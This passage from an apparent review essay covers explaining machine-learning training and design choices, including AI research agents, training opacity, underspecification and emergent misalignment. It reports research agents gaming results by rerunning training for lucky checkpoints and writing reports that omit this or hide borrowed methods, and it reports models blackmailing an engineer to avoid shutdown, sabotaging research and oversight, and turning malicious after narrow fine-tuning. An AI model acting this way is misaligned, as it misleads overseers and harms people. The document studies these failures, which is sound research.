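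HyperSHAP's results depend heavily on the default configuration. If the default is already the best configuration, every tunability value is zero, which a careless reader could take to mean that the hyperparameters don't matter. The method can also require a lot of computation, since ten hyperparameters have 1,024 subsets and measuring tunability requires a search for each. In practice, a surrogate replaces most of the training, and its errors carry over into the results. When Wever and colleagues examined a surrogate during a search of about 6,000 trials, its estimates of which hyperparameters mattered most were accurate early, but its estimates of their interactions needed far more trials. Architecture search adds a further difficulty because some hyperparameters, such as the width of a twelfth layer, exist only in some networks. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) extends importance scores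 to search spaces of this kind.

These tools can turn a log into a partial design justification after the search has ended, because the log already contains the alternatives and their scores. An ordinary training record rarely allows this. The justification covers only alternatives inside the search space, and it does not explain their scores. A developer can learn that momentum improved the score by up to 8 points, but not how it helped the model. Wever and colleagues warn that organisations could use such explanations to whitewash questionable decisions.

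### What users want to know

Drozdal and colleagues (2020) studied what data scientists need to know before they trust an automated pipeline. Adding information about the process increased trust, and the participants cared most about performance measures and visualisations. That result should worry anyone who hopes that users will demand reasons for design choices, because every search already provides a performance measure. A 2021 study by Xin and colleagues, cited by Wever and colleagues, points the other way for high-stakes projects, where the lack of interpretability led some users to build their models by hand.

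Which explanation is useful probably depends on who is asking. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) compiled 112 questions that domain experts, data analysts and data scientists might ask. They describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The doctor or road-safety manager who receives the list wants to know what would happen if they intervened, and whether the data can be trusted in all conditions. Paterakis and colleagues say that how to make automated results intelligible to non-experts is still an unsolved problem. A hyperparameter importance score would help the doctor even less than the list of variables.

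### Agents that write their own reasons

By 2026, AI agents were running searches in which they proposed new methods, wrote the code and explained their choices in ordinary English. This looks like a great advance for design justification, since random search produced no explanations.

The agents are good at finding settings that work. In *TasteVal*, a model designed experiments while a fixed coding agent ran them, with 40 hours on one GPU for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human experts to reach the same scores. These results don't show that agents have good evidence for each choice. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later dismissed any single improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely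 repeated an experiment with a different seed. But in Prime Intellect's study, agents measured the noise for themselves in 62 of about 100 runs, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. The stronger agents also retested the parts of their recipes and removed those that had stopped helping.

Automated search makes some choices only because they improve a score. *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that Andrej Karpathy's automated research program found improvements that included changes to the random seed, though nobody could give a design reason for preferring one seed to another.

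An agent asked to write a report will still give reasons, and they can be misleading. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique. The benchmark was SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical training and benefited from random variation. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports described the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them.

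A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly reimplementing SDPO, which it had probably encountered in training. Its report didn't mention SDPO, but the log contains a search for that name in the starting code. Someone who read only the report would have credited the design to reasoning that may never have taken place. Such borrowing is probably common, since Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' chosen submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. Most human submissions also combined published parts, so borrowing isn't a fault in itself. But the published evidence for a part is often the best justification available for using it, and readers miss that evidence when a report omits the source.

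An agent's stated rationale can fail to explain a design choice even when the agent is honest. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, list two recurring failures from four attempts to automate a research paper. Agents fell back on defaults from their training data, and their implementations drifted from the plan when the work became difficult. In the second case, the stated reason may have been the agent's real reason for the planned design, but the finished model has a different design.

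*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) provides some evidence on whether an agent's stated judgement reflects the work it has done. Six models proposed 415 small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold and ranked them. Other agents then tried to run them all. The forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model forecast about as accurately from only the original paper and the written proposals, without having done the reading and searching. The study did not show that the experiments the agents ranked highest were better than the ones they had written down first, though with only seven papers it could easily have missed a modest advantage. Still, if a fresh copy can forecast equally well, a persuasive rationale is weak evidence that the agent's earlier work shaped the decision.

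A rationale can be useful even if it played no part in the choice, because it can suggest an experiment. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, the model Kimi K3 worked on a step of the Muon optimiser that is supposed to bring a set of scaling factors close to 1. The standard coefficients left them between 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 calculated new coefficients that kept them within 0.001 of 1, which looked like an improvement. It then trained with both sets, and the loss was slightly higher with the new one (3.28895, compared with 3.28684), so the mathematics alone would have seemed to justify a change that didn't help.

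### Logs that would settle it

Repeated ablations can show whether an agent's choice was good. Why the agent made it is a separate question about the agent's history, and different parts of that history need different records.

| Question | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| How many alternatives did the agent try? | Every run it launched, including crashes and cancellations, with code, seed and score |
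| Did the reason come before the result? | A time-stamped prediction and decision rule |
| Did it borrow the idea? | The files it opened, its searches and its working notes |
| Did it build what it described? | The exact code behind the final score |
| Did the stated reason affect the choice? | A saved state from which someone can replay the decision |

Several of these records already exist. Prime Intellect has published its agents' traces, notebooks and a ledger of runs, and each attempt at a record produces a file with the exact source code and all eight losses. Predictions are easy to add. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions for stopping a run. They also gave an auditing model the full transcripts and logs, and people then confirmed any cheating it flagged. A similar audit could compare a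 write-up with the runs behind it, as Owen and Bye did.

An agent's working notes deserve more trust than its final report, because it writes them before it knows the outcome. The notes exposed the reruns in Epoch AI's test. Notes that showed nothing wrong would have been much weaker evidence, because an agent can act on something it never writes down, and using a method remembered from training leaves no record of an opened file.

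Replaying the decision would be a more direct test. Suppose an agent writes that it chose method A because A had a lower loss than B in an earlier trial. An investigator could restore the agent to the moment before the choice, swap the two losses in its log, and let it choose again. They would run the choice several times with the original log and several times with the altered one, to allow for chance. If the agent picks A just as often after the swap, the loss was probably not the reason. The test requires the same version of the model, its instructions and everything it had read by then. Prime Intellect's public archive includes the reasoning of open-weight models but not of closed ones. For most of the best-performing agents in its study, only the companies that built them could therefore run the full test.

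## Whether a complete record of training explains the result

Replaying an agent's decision could show why the agent chose a setting, but not how that setting and the data together made the trained model behave as it does. A complete training record might seem to settle this, because gradient descent follows a rule that anyone can write down. With a constant learning rate, the weights after T steps are exactly

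w(T) = w(0) − η [g(1) + g(2) + … + g(T)]

where g(t) is the gradient at step t. For the review classifier the sum had a single term, and that was explanation enough. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights and took 450,000 pretraining steps, which makes about 170 quadrillion separate changes. Someone who read one change per second would need more than five billion years. At the end they would know how every weight got its value, and they might still have no idea why the model behaves as it does.

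The Apertus developers were in a similar position when they couldn't say why their best data had barely helped their larger model.

### What exactly is opaque

Philosophers have several names for what is missing here. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) set out definitions by Søgaard and by Boge, and Stein and Raidl add their own.

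| Term | Proposed by | What people don't understand |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-opacity | Søgaard (2023) | Why the network gives a certain output for a certain input |
| Training-opacity | Søgaard (2023) | How the training data led to the network's parameters |
| How-opacity | Boge (2022) | How the network alters its function in response to data |
| What-opacity | Boge (2022) | What the network learned |
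| Learning opacity | Stein and Raidl | The behaviour of the weights during training, and related phenomena |

The skin classifier treated rulers as a sign of cancer. Why it called one photograph malignant is a question about inference. A researcher who covers the rulers and sees the predictions change has found out part of what the network learned, without following any weight updates. Training-opacity concerns how updates based on the photographs produced weights that detect rulers, and it is very close to Boge's how-opacity.

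Søgaard defines training-opacity by what human experts can say "upon inspection", but doesn't specify what they may inspect. If they have only the finished network, a good training log would remove some of the opacity, for example by showing the order of the training data. The harder case is an expert who has the complete record and still can't explain the result.

Learning opacity is a wider term that covers, for example, how fast training converges and "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new data long after memorising its training data. The Apertus puzzle is a case of learning opacity because it concerns the course of the whole run, not the origin of particular weights. Stein and Raidl deliberately don't commit to one definition of understanding, which lets them discuss many kinds of difficulty but makes it harder to tell when someone has overcome learning opacity.

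Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency that apply to any complicated program. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm the program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel argues that people can have each without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, were meant to calculate, but discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. When cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope, people cannot find the problem by examining the algorithm or the code.

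A full training record provides run transparency for the training program, and published code makes structural transparency possible for anyone who can understand it. Functional transparency, like "algorithmic transparency", is ambiguous because it can refer to the learning procedure or to what the finished network does. Creel notes in a footnote that the term applies to both. Most of the dispute over whether training is transparent comes from this ambiguity.

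### The case that training is already transparent

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, argue that the training procedure is both functionally and structurally transparent. The procedure repeatedly adjusts weights to lower a loss, good public code exists for many architectures, and students in a first course often write their own version. Duede and Davey see "nothing mysterious or opaque" in how people train a network.

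Duede and Davey are mainly interested in mathematical proof. In 1977 Appel and Haken used a computer to check 1,834 graphs for their proof of the Four Colour Theorem. Nobody could repeat the work by hand, but Appel and Haken knew what the program was doing at every point. Duede and Davey imagine a network that learns from examples to recognise graphs that can be coloured with four colours, and never makes a mistake in testing. Its results for the 1,834 graphs would not give anyone the same kind of knowledge, because nobody would know what procedure it was following. Duede and Davey therefore accept that the trained network is opaque, and they attribute this partly to the way training assigns the weights, which they call autonomous and partly random.

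The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but mean different things by "how". Duede and Davey ask how people train networks, which textbooks explain. Stein and Raidl ask how a particular course of training comes about, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. They accept that the learning algorithm, with its settings, data and code, gives researchers a complete and accurate description of the process. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, add to the confusion of terms by saying that complexity, not opacity, is the obstacle to a theory. Stein and Raidl say that the opacity comes from complexity, so the two views barely differ.

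The choice of words still matters in practice. A developer who trains a model with standard public code could truthfully call the training transparent in Duede and Davey's sense, but this would not tell a patient with asthma why the pneumonia model had classed them as low-risk.

Another, more hopeful argument for openness is that the engineers who trained a network can't read meaning into its weights any better than a competent outsider could. Their only advantage is knowing how they collected the data and how they chose and configured the model, and they could disclose all of that. By this argument, ordinary software would be the bigger problem for openness, since its programmers understand code that outsiders find baffling.

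This is broadly right about the weights, but it understates what insiders can do. The Apertus team could test its guess about the learning rate because it had the checkpoints and the computing power for new training runs. Publishing checkpoints removes only part of that advantage, because few outsiders have a supercomputer. Even if disclosure removed all of it, insiders and outsiders might both be unable to explain the model.

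### Stein and Raidl's argument

Stein and Raidl compare training with natural systems that scientists call complex, such as the atmosphere or a population of animals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Small changes in how a developer sets the starting weights can greatly change the course of training.
2. Training contains feedback. Each weight's update depends on the gradient, the gradient depends on all the weights, and every update changes it again.
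3. The course of training also depends on the data and its order, often in ways that experts can't anticipate.
4. These properties make training hard to foresee and hard to describe by any theory simpler than the run itself.
5. They are fundamental to how networks learn, so damping or removing them would fundamentally change that learning.
6. Some of the opacity may therefore be irreducible.

The fourth step relies on a standard they call pragmatic understanding. Researchers have it if they can predict a set-up's characteristic consequences without exact calculation, and can use that knowledge to get the training behaviour they want.

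### Sensitivity to the starting weights

Stein and Raidl support their first premise with evidence from two influential papers. Glorot and Bengio (2010) found that, for one type of unit, test error could differ by up to 12 per cent between two ways of drawing the starting weights. In He et al. (2015), a network converged with one method but not with another. In each paper, the methods differed only in a parameter of the random distribution.

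These results show sensitivity, but they are weak evidence of opacity because researchers understand this case fairly well. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs of about size 1, each multiplied by a random weight with standard deviation s. The sum has a standard deviation of about s√n, which is 100 for 10,000 inputs and s = 1. The units in Glorot and Bengio's example respond strongly to sums near zero but level off beyond about 3 in either direction, so at 100 their slope is practically zero and training hardly changes the weights feeding into them. Choosing s = 1/√n keeps the sum's standard deviation near 1. Understanding training also justifies this design choice, since a developer can say in advance what would go wrong with a larger s.

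Simon and colleagues describe another case in which the starting scale has predictable effects. A small "student" network learned to imitate an even smaller "teacher". When the experimenters multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the teacher's. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved. Theorists call these regimes rich and lazy, and can derive them for networks of infinite width. This looks like pragmatic understanding, at least for simple networks.

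The exact starting values are a different matter. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and finished training both with the same data in the same order. They removed all other sources of randomness. To compare the results, they mixed the two sets of final weights, w and w′, in different proportions α and measured how far the loss rose above the weighted average of the two networks:

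barrier = max over α of [L(αw + (1−α)w′) − αL(w) − (1−α)L(w′)]

A high barrier means that the networks ended in different low-loss regions. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to cause this.

The sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. The distance between the copies also didn't grow exponentially, which it would in a textbook chaotic system. So the first premise holds mainly early in training from random weights.

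The claim is also about weights. Both copies reached similar accuracy, and if they behaved the same way, a user wouldn't care which region of low loss each came from.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models produced by the same training procedure often behave differently. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the usual kind. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from one shared checkpoint, varying the seed and how they initialised the new weights. They then tested all the models on harder images. The table shows the average accuracy in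 per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the ResNet scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on the corrupted images. Two copies with almost the same accuracy on ordinary images still disagreed on about 16 per cent of them.

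The medical results are less clear-cut. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and this difference was unlikely to be due to chance, according to a statistical test. Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied in their accuracy for different skin types. Sampling noise could account for the variation in three of the four types examined. It was a less likely explanation for the fourth (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory, and one such value out of four is weak evidence.

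Underspecification limits how much a record of training can explain. The skin classifier relied on rulers because of a pattern in the data, so another copy trained on the same photographs would probably have done the same. The data and the objective can explain that fault, and they can also explain why all 50 ResNets did badly on pixelated images, which were presumably rare in the training set. But they can't explain why one copy did 11 points worse than another, because both copies had the same data and objective. Only the seed differed, which gives a developer nothing to act on. The developer could say only that the training procedure allows both outcomes and that chance decided between them.

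The random seed may matter less as language models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions were nearly uniform at first, quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply, and finally converged again slowly. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Models agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, with nine new seeds at each of five model sizes, and found that training dynamics were highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlying runs.

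Those Pythia models have at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Models that agree very well on average can also differ under stress, as the 50 ResNets did. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times, and the resulting models differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes.

### Feedback and sensitivity to data

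Feedback makes training hard to follow, but it doesn't always prevent an explanation. Consider a network with two weights in a row, a and b, which outputs ab when the input is 1. Let the right answer be 1 and the loss ½(ab − 1)². The slope for a is (ab − 1)b and the slope for b is (ab − 1)a, so each weight controls how fast the other one learns. If both start at 0.1 and the learning rate is small, the output closely follows

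ab = 1 / (1 + 99e^(−2t))

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The output starts at 0.01 and has reached only 0.07 at t = 1, but it is 0.36 at t = 2 and 0.80 at t = 3. Someone watching the loss might wonder why the network learned almost nothing and then suddenly improved. The reason is that two small weights hold each other back until both have grown. If they start at −0.1 instead, they end near −1 rather than 1, yet the output follows the same curve, and the same explanation applies.

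This is the smallest example of a deep linear network, one of the solvable cases that Simon and colleagues cite as evidence that a theory of training is emerging. Nobody has such a formula for the individual weights of a realistic network, and Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be why. But their example of feedback, a population of predators and their prey, suggests a way around the problem. A pair of equations describes how the two populations rise and fall without modelling each hunt, as Stein and Raidl acknowledge in a footnote.

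Without a theory of the weights, researchers have to rely on experiments. Stein and Raidl list familiar weaknesses of experiments, such as designs that favour the result the researcher wants. Better experiments can reduce these, so the weaknesses don't show that anything about training is irreducibly opaque.

Koh and Liang (2017) showed how sensitive a model can be to its training data. They altered one training image so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference, and retraining changed the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that researchers can't always anticipate the effects of data by looking at it. This is true, but Koh and Liang calculated the alteration using an early method of data attribution, so someone with the right tool could anticipate effects that visual inspection would miss. Stein and Raidl also leave open whether explanations of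 training that hold for one dataset carry over to another, because they know of no studies that have checked.

The fifth premise is too strong. A network that didn't respond to its data would learn nothing, so nobody could remove that property, but it is possible to weaken the others. Kwok and colleagues reduced instability in the early phase by using wider or shallower networks and a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Some instability remained, and the networks still learned.

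The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that nobody should expect a short account of how each weight in a large network got its value. Some features of the result could still be explained. Stein and Raidl seem to see this, since they write only that some opacity "may be irreducible" and end by suggesting that researchers look for the right level of coarse-graining, meaning how much fine detail a description should leave out.

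### Regularities above the level of the weights

One of their examples shows what a coarser description can predict. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. After ten rounds, a start of 0.51 gives 0.530 and a start of 0.52 gives 0.996, so a small error in the starting value can make the prediction badly wrong. Yet for almost every starting value, about a third of the numbers in a long sequence will be above 0.75. Mathematicians can prove this without computing any particular sequence.

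Simon and colleagues think that training will turn out to be similar. They propose a "learning mechanics", which would describe aggregate quantities in the way that physics describes the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. The best-known regularity is the scaling law. Within a family of models, the test loss falls as a power of the model's size N, provided that data and computing power aren't the limit:

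L(N) = c N^(−α)

If α were 0.1, for example, a model ten times as large would have 0.79 times the loss. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and compute. Developers can fit such a curve to small models and predict the loss of a large model before training it, but they can't predict any of its weights.

A law can make accurate predictions before anyone can explain why it holds. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were accurate long before Newton explained them. They say nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. *Renormalizable Spectral-Shell Dynamics as the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* (2025) proposes an answer. It divides a model's error into bands, or "shells", from coarse to fine, and follows how error moves between them during training. The exact equations connect every component of the error with the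 others, so the theory assumes that, at a large enough scale, these interactions amount to a simple net flow across the boundaries between shells. Its derivation of power laws with definite exponents depends on that assumption. Simon and colleagues, writing four months later, found that no theory could yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic models and data.

Another regularity, the "edge of stability", comes closer to a real explanation. Suppose that the loss near its minimum is ½sw², where s measures how sharply it curves. One step of gradient descent then gives

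w ← w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w overshoots the minimum but still converges. With a sharpness of 25, the factor is −1.5 and w moves further away at every step. The limit is a sharpness of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, or 20 here. When researchers train ordinary networks with gradients computed on the whole dataset, the sharpness in the steepest direction rises towards 2/η and then stays near it, across networks of different designs. So the learning rate predicts a measurable property of the trained network. The calculation explains where the limit lies, but not why the sharpness rises to it or why training doesn't diverge when it gets there. Large language models are trained on batches rather than the whole dataset at once, and with other optimisers, so the formula doesn't carry over to them directly.

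These results show that training isn't opaque at every level, but they don't yet help much with the behaviour that regulators and users ask about. Two models can have the same loss and the same sharpness while only one is fooled by pixelated images, and a scaling law fitted to the pneumonia data would have predicted the error rate without revealing anything about asthma. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory shouldn't try to describe everything. Particular behaviours fall at a level of detail between the total loss and a single weight, and researchers have to investigate them case by case.

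People can sometimes rely on a model without such an explanation. Doboszewski and Elder argue this for images of black holes, where telescopes collect data faster than astronomers can analyse it and machine learning could speed up the work. They would trust an opaque program only where other methods independently check its results, and then they see little need to make it explainable. Underspecification makes this condition harder to meet. The standard test didn't reveal the differences between the ten eye-disease models, so a clinic with a new type of camera would need to test its model on photographs from that camera. It would also need to test the exact copy it planned to use, because another copy trained on the same data might give different results.

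## Tracing a behaviour back to its training

Testing the exact copy of a model that a clinic plans to use can reveal a fault, but whoever has to fix the fault needs to know what in the training produced it. A good explanation from training does three things:

1. It names a cause in the data, the objective or the procedure.
2. It says what the model would have done without that cause.
3. It predicts a case that nobody used in working out the explanation.

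The skin classifier learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer because doctors had photographed malignant lesions next to a ruler more often than harmless ones. If rulers had been equally common in both kinds of photograph, relying on them would not have helped the classifier. The explanation also predicts that placing a ruler beside a harmless mole will raise the mole's cancer score.

It is often hard to establish what would have happened without the cause. A developer who deletes a tenth of the data also shortens the training, unless they add other data, and then their choice of replacement affects the result. Results also vary by chance, as they did among the 50 ResNet copies with different seeds. If a developer changed the data, retrained once and gained five points on pixelated images, the gain could easily be luck.

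### Retraining with one thing changed

The most direct test of a suspected cause is to retrain the model with only that cause changed. Anthropic ran a series of such tests after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The models sometimes threatened to expose him.

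*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considers three possible causes. The safety training might have accidentally encouraged such behaviour. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, since it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and hardly covered agents that use tools. In that case the model would fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories, where many of them turn against people.

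To test the last idea, they further trained a base model, one that has had only pretraining, on 14 million tokens of newly written stories about well-behaved AIs. They then fine-tuned it on a general set of chats. They trained a comparison model on the same chats but not the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, although the stories did not target blackmail or the test scenarios. Training on a larger collection, which added documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

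Other experiments changed the fine-tuning data for one released model, Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Extra fine-tuning data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The model resists temptations similar to those in the test (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of temptations, but the replies discuss the ethics | About 3% |
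| More of the same (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting of the replies | 19% |

The model always does the right thing in the second and third rows, so the large difference between them must come from something else in the replies. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. The last row fits this, because it leaves out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to follow Anthropic's principles more closely. But rewriting can change a reply's length and tone as well as its reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

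The advice data did better on the third criterion than the data that imitated the test. Training on scenarios like those in the test lowered the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Training on the advice data did reduce misbehaviour in the audit, even though it put the user in the dilemma instead of the model.

These experiments give stronger evidence about the remedy than about the original cause. Stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail even if stories about bad ones had never produced it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Repeating pretraining without the bad stories would be a more direct test, but extremely expensive. Kutasov and colleagues also argue against the other two causes on the grounds that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But that training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness,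 so it provides little evidence about the side effects of training on coding or mathematics.

A behaviour can also depend on two stages of training together. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed, so the fine-tuning data alone could not explain the difference.

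### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change in training could have broad effects. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it did so about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original model never did.

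*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes control experiments in which the effect did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or when it contained insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational version had the same flaws, so flawed code can't be the whole cause. The important factor seems to be that the assistant gives people dangerous code without telling them.

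Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared fine-tuning on secure and insecure code in two OpenAI models and two much larger versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Within each family, the training recipe was the same for both kinds of code. All four models became less aligned after fine-tuning on insecure code.

If the cause is harmful help in general, other kinds of harmful help should have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to help write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-4o, with different seeds, on each set of answers. Every set of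 wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each of its own answers and has no bad examples to copy. But the prediction held only partly when Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

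*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours the explanation that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Training it on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same fine-tuning. Erosion of safety training therefore can't be the main cause in that experiment, because there was little to erode.

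The researchers' explanation is that pretraining leaves a model able to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones. To look for these characters, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that most reliably made it misbehave. The most effective was active in passages about toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

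This is good evidence about what fine-tuning changed inside the model, but it doesn't show where the feature came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for its origin in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for the ones most closely connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible source, but a feature that detects villains would respond to them wherever it came from. Only pretraining a model without such stories could show whether it needs them to learn the feature.

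Some later work attempts a harder test, which is to predict a behaviour before training produces it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could partly predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant internal directions before creating any misaligned model, and compared them with random directions. This guards against finding a pattern in a misaligned model and then calling it the cause of the misalignment.

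Even controlled retraining can give misleading results if two things change at once. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly fast recovery in its experiments, but traced most of it to differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could still become misaligned again, and recover again, through repeated rounds of training. Wang and colleagues' result may not have this flaw, but the same check is worth running on it and on Anthropic's rewritten replies.

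### The influence function

Retraining tests one suspected cause at a time, and a pretraining corpus contains billions of possible causes. Data attribution methods aim to estimate what each training example contributed to a behaviour without retraining the model. The best-known method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017.

Suppose that training has found the weights w* that minimise the average loss J over N examples. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. The new best weights w(ε) lie where the slope of the total loss is zero:

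∇J(w(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, w(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 shows how the weights respond:

H (dw/dε) + ∇L(z, w*) = 0, so dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w*)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how the loss curves in every direction. A steep curve holds the weights in place, so dividing by the curvature makes sense. To find the effect on some behaviour f, such as the probability of a certain answer, multiply by the slope of f:

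influence of z on f = −∇f(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w*)

Adding a second copy of the example corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing the example to ε = −1/N.

A model with one weight can illustrate this. It predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance x by the weight w, and its loss for a true fare y is ½(wx − y)². It is trained on three trips: 1 km for £1, 1 km for £3, and 2 km for £4. The weight that minimises the total loss is £2 per km, so the model predicts £6 for a 3 km trip. How much did the £1 trip contribute to that prediction?

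| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the behaviour, 3w | | 3 |
| Hessian, the average of x² | (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 | 2 |
| Slope of the example's loss | (2 × 1 − 1) × 1 | 1 |
| Influence | −3 × ½ × 1 | −1.5 |
| Estimated effect of removing the trip | −1.5 × −⅓ | +£0.50 |

The estimated prediction without the cheap trip is £6.50. Retraining on the other two trips gives a weight of £2.20 and a prediction of £6.60. The estimate is slightly too low because removing a trip also changes the curvature, which the formula treats as fixed. With three thousand trips instead of three, the difference would be negligible.

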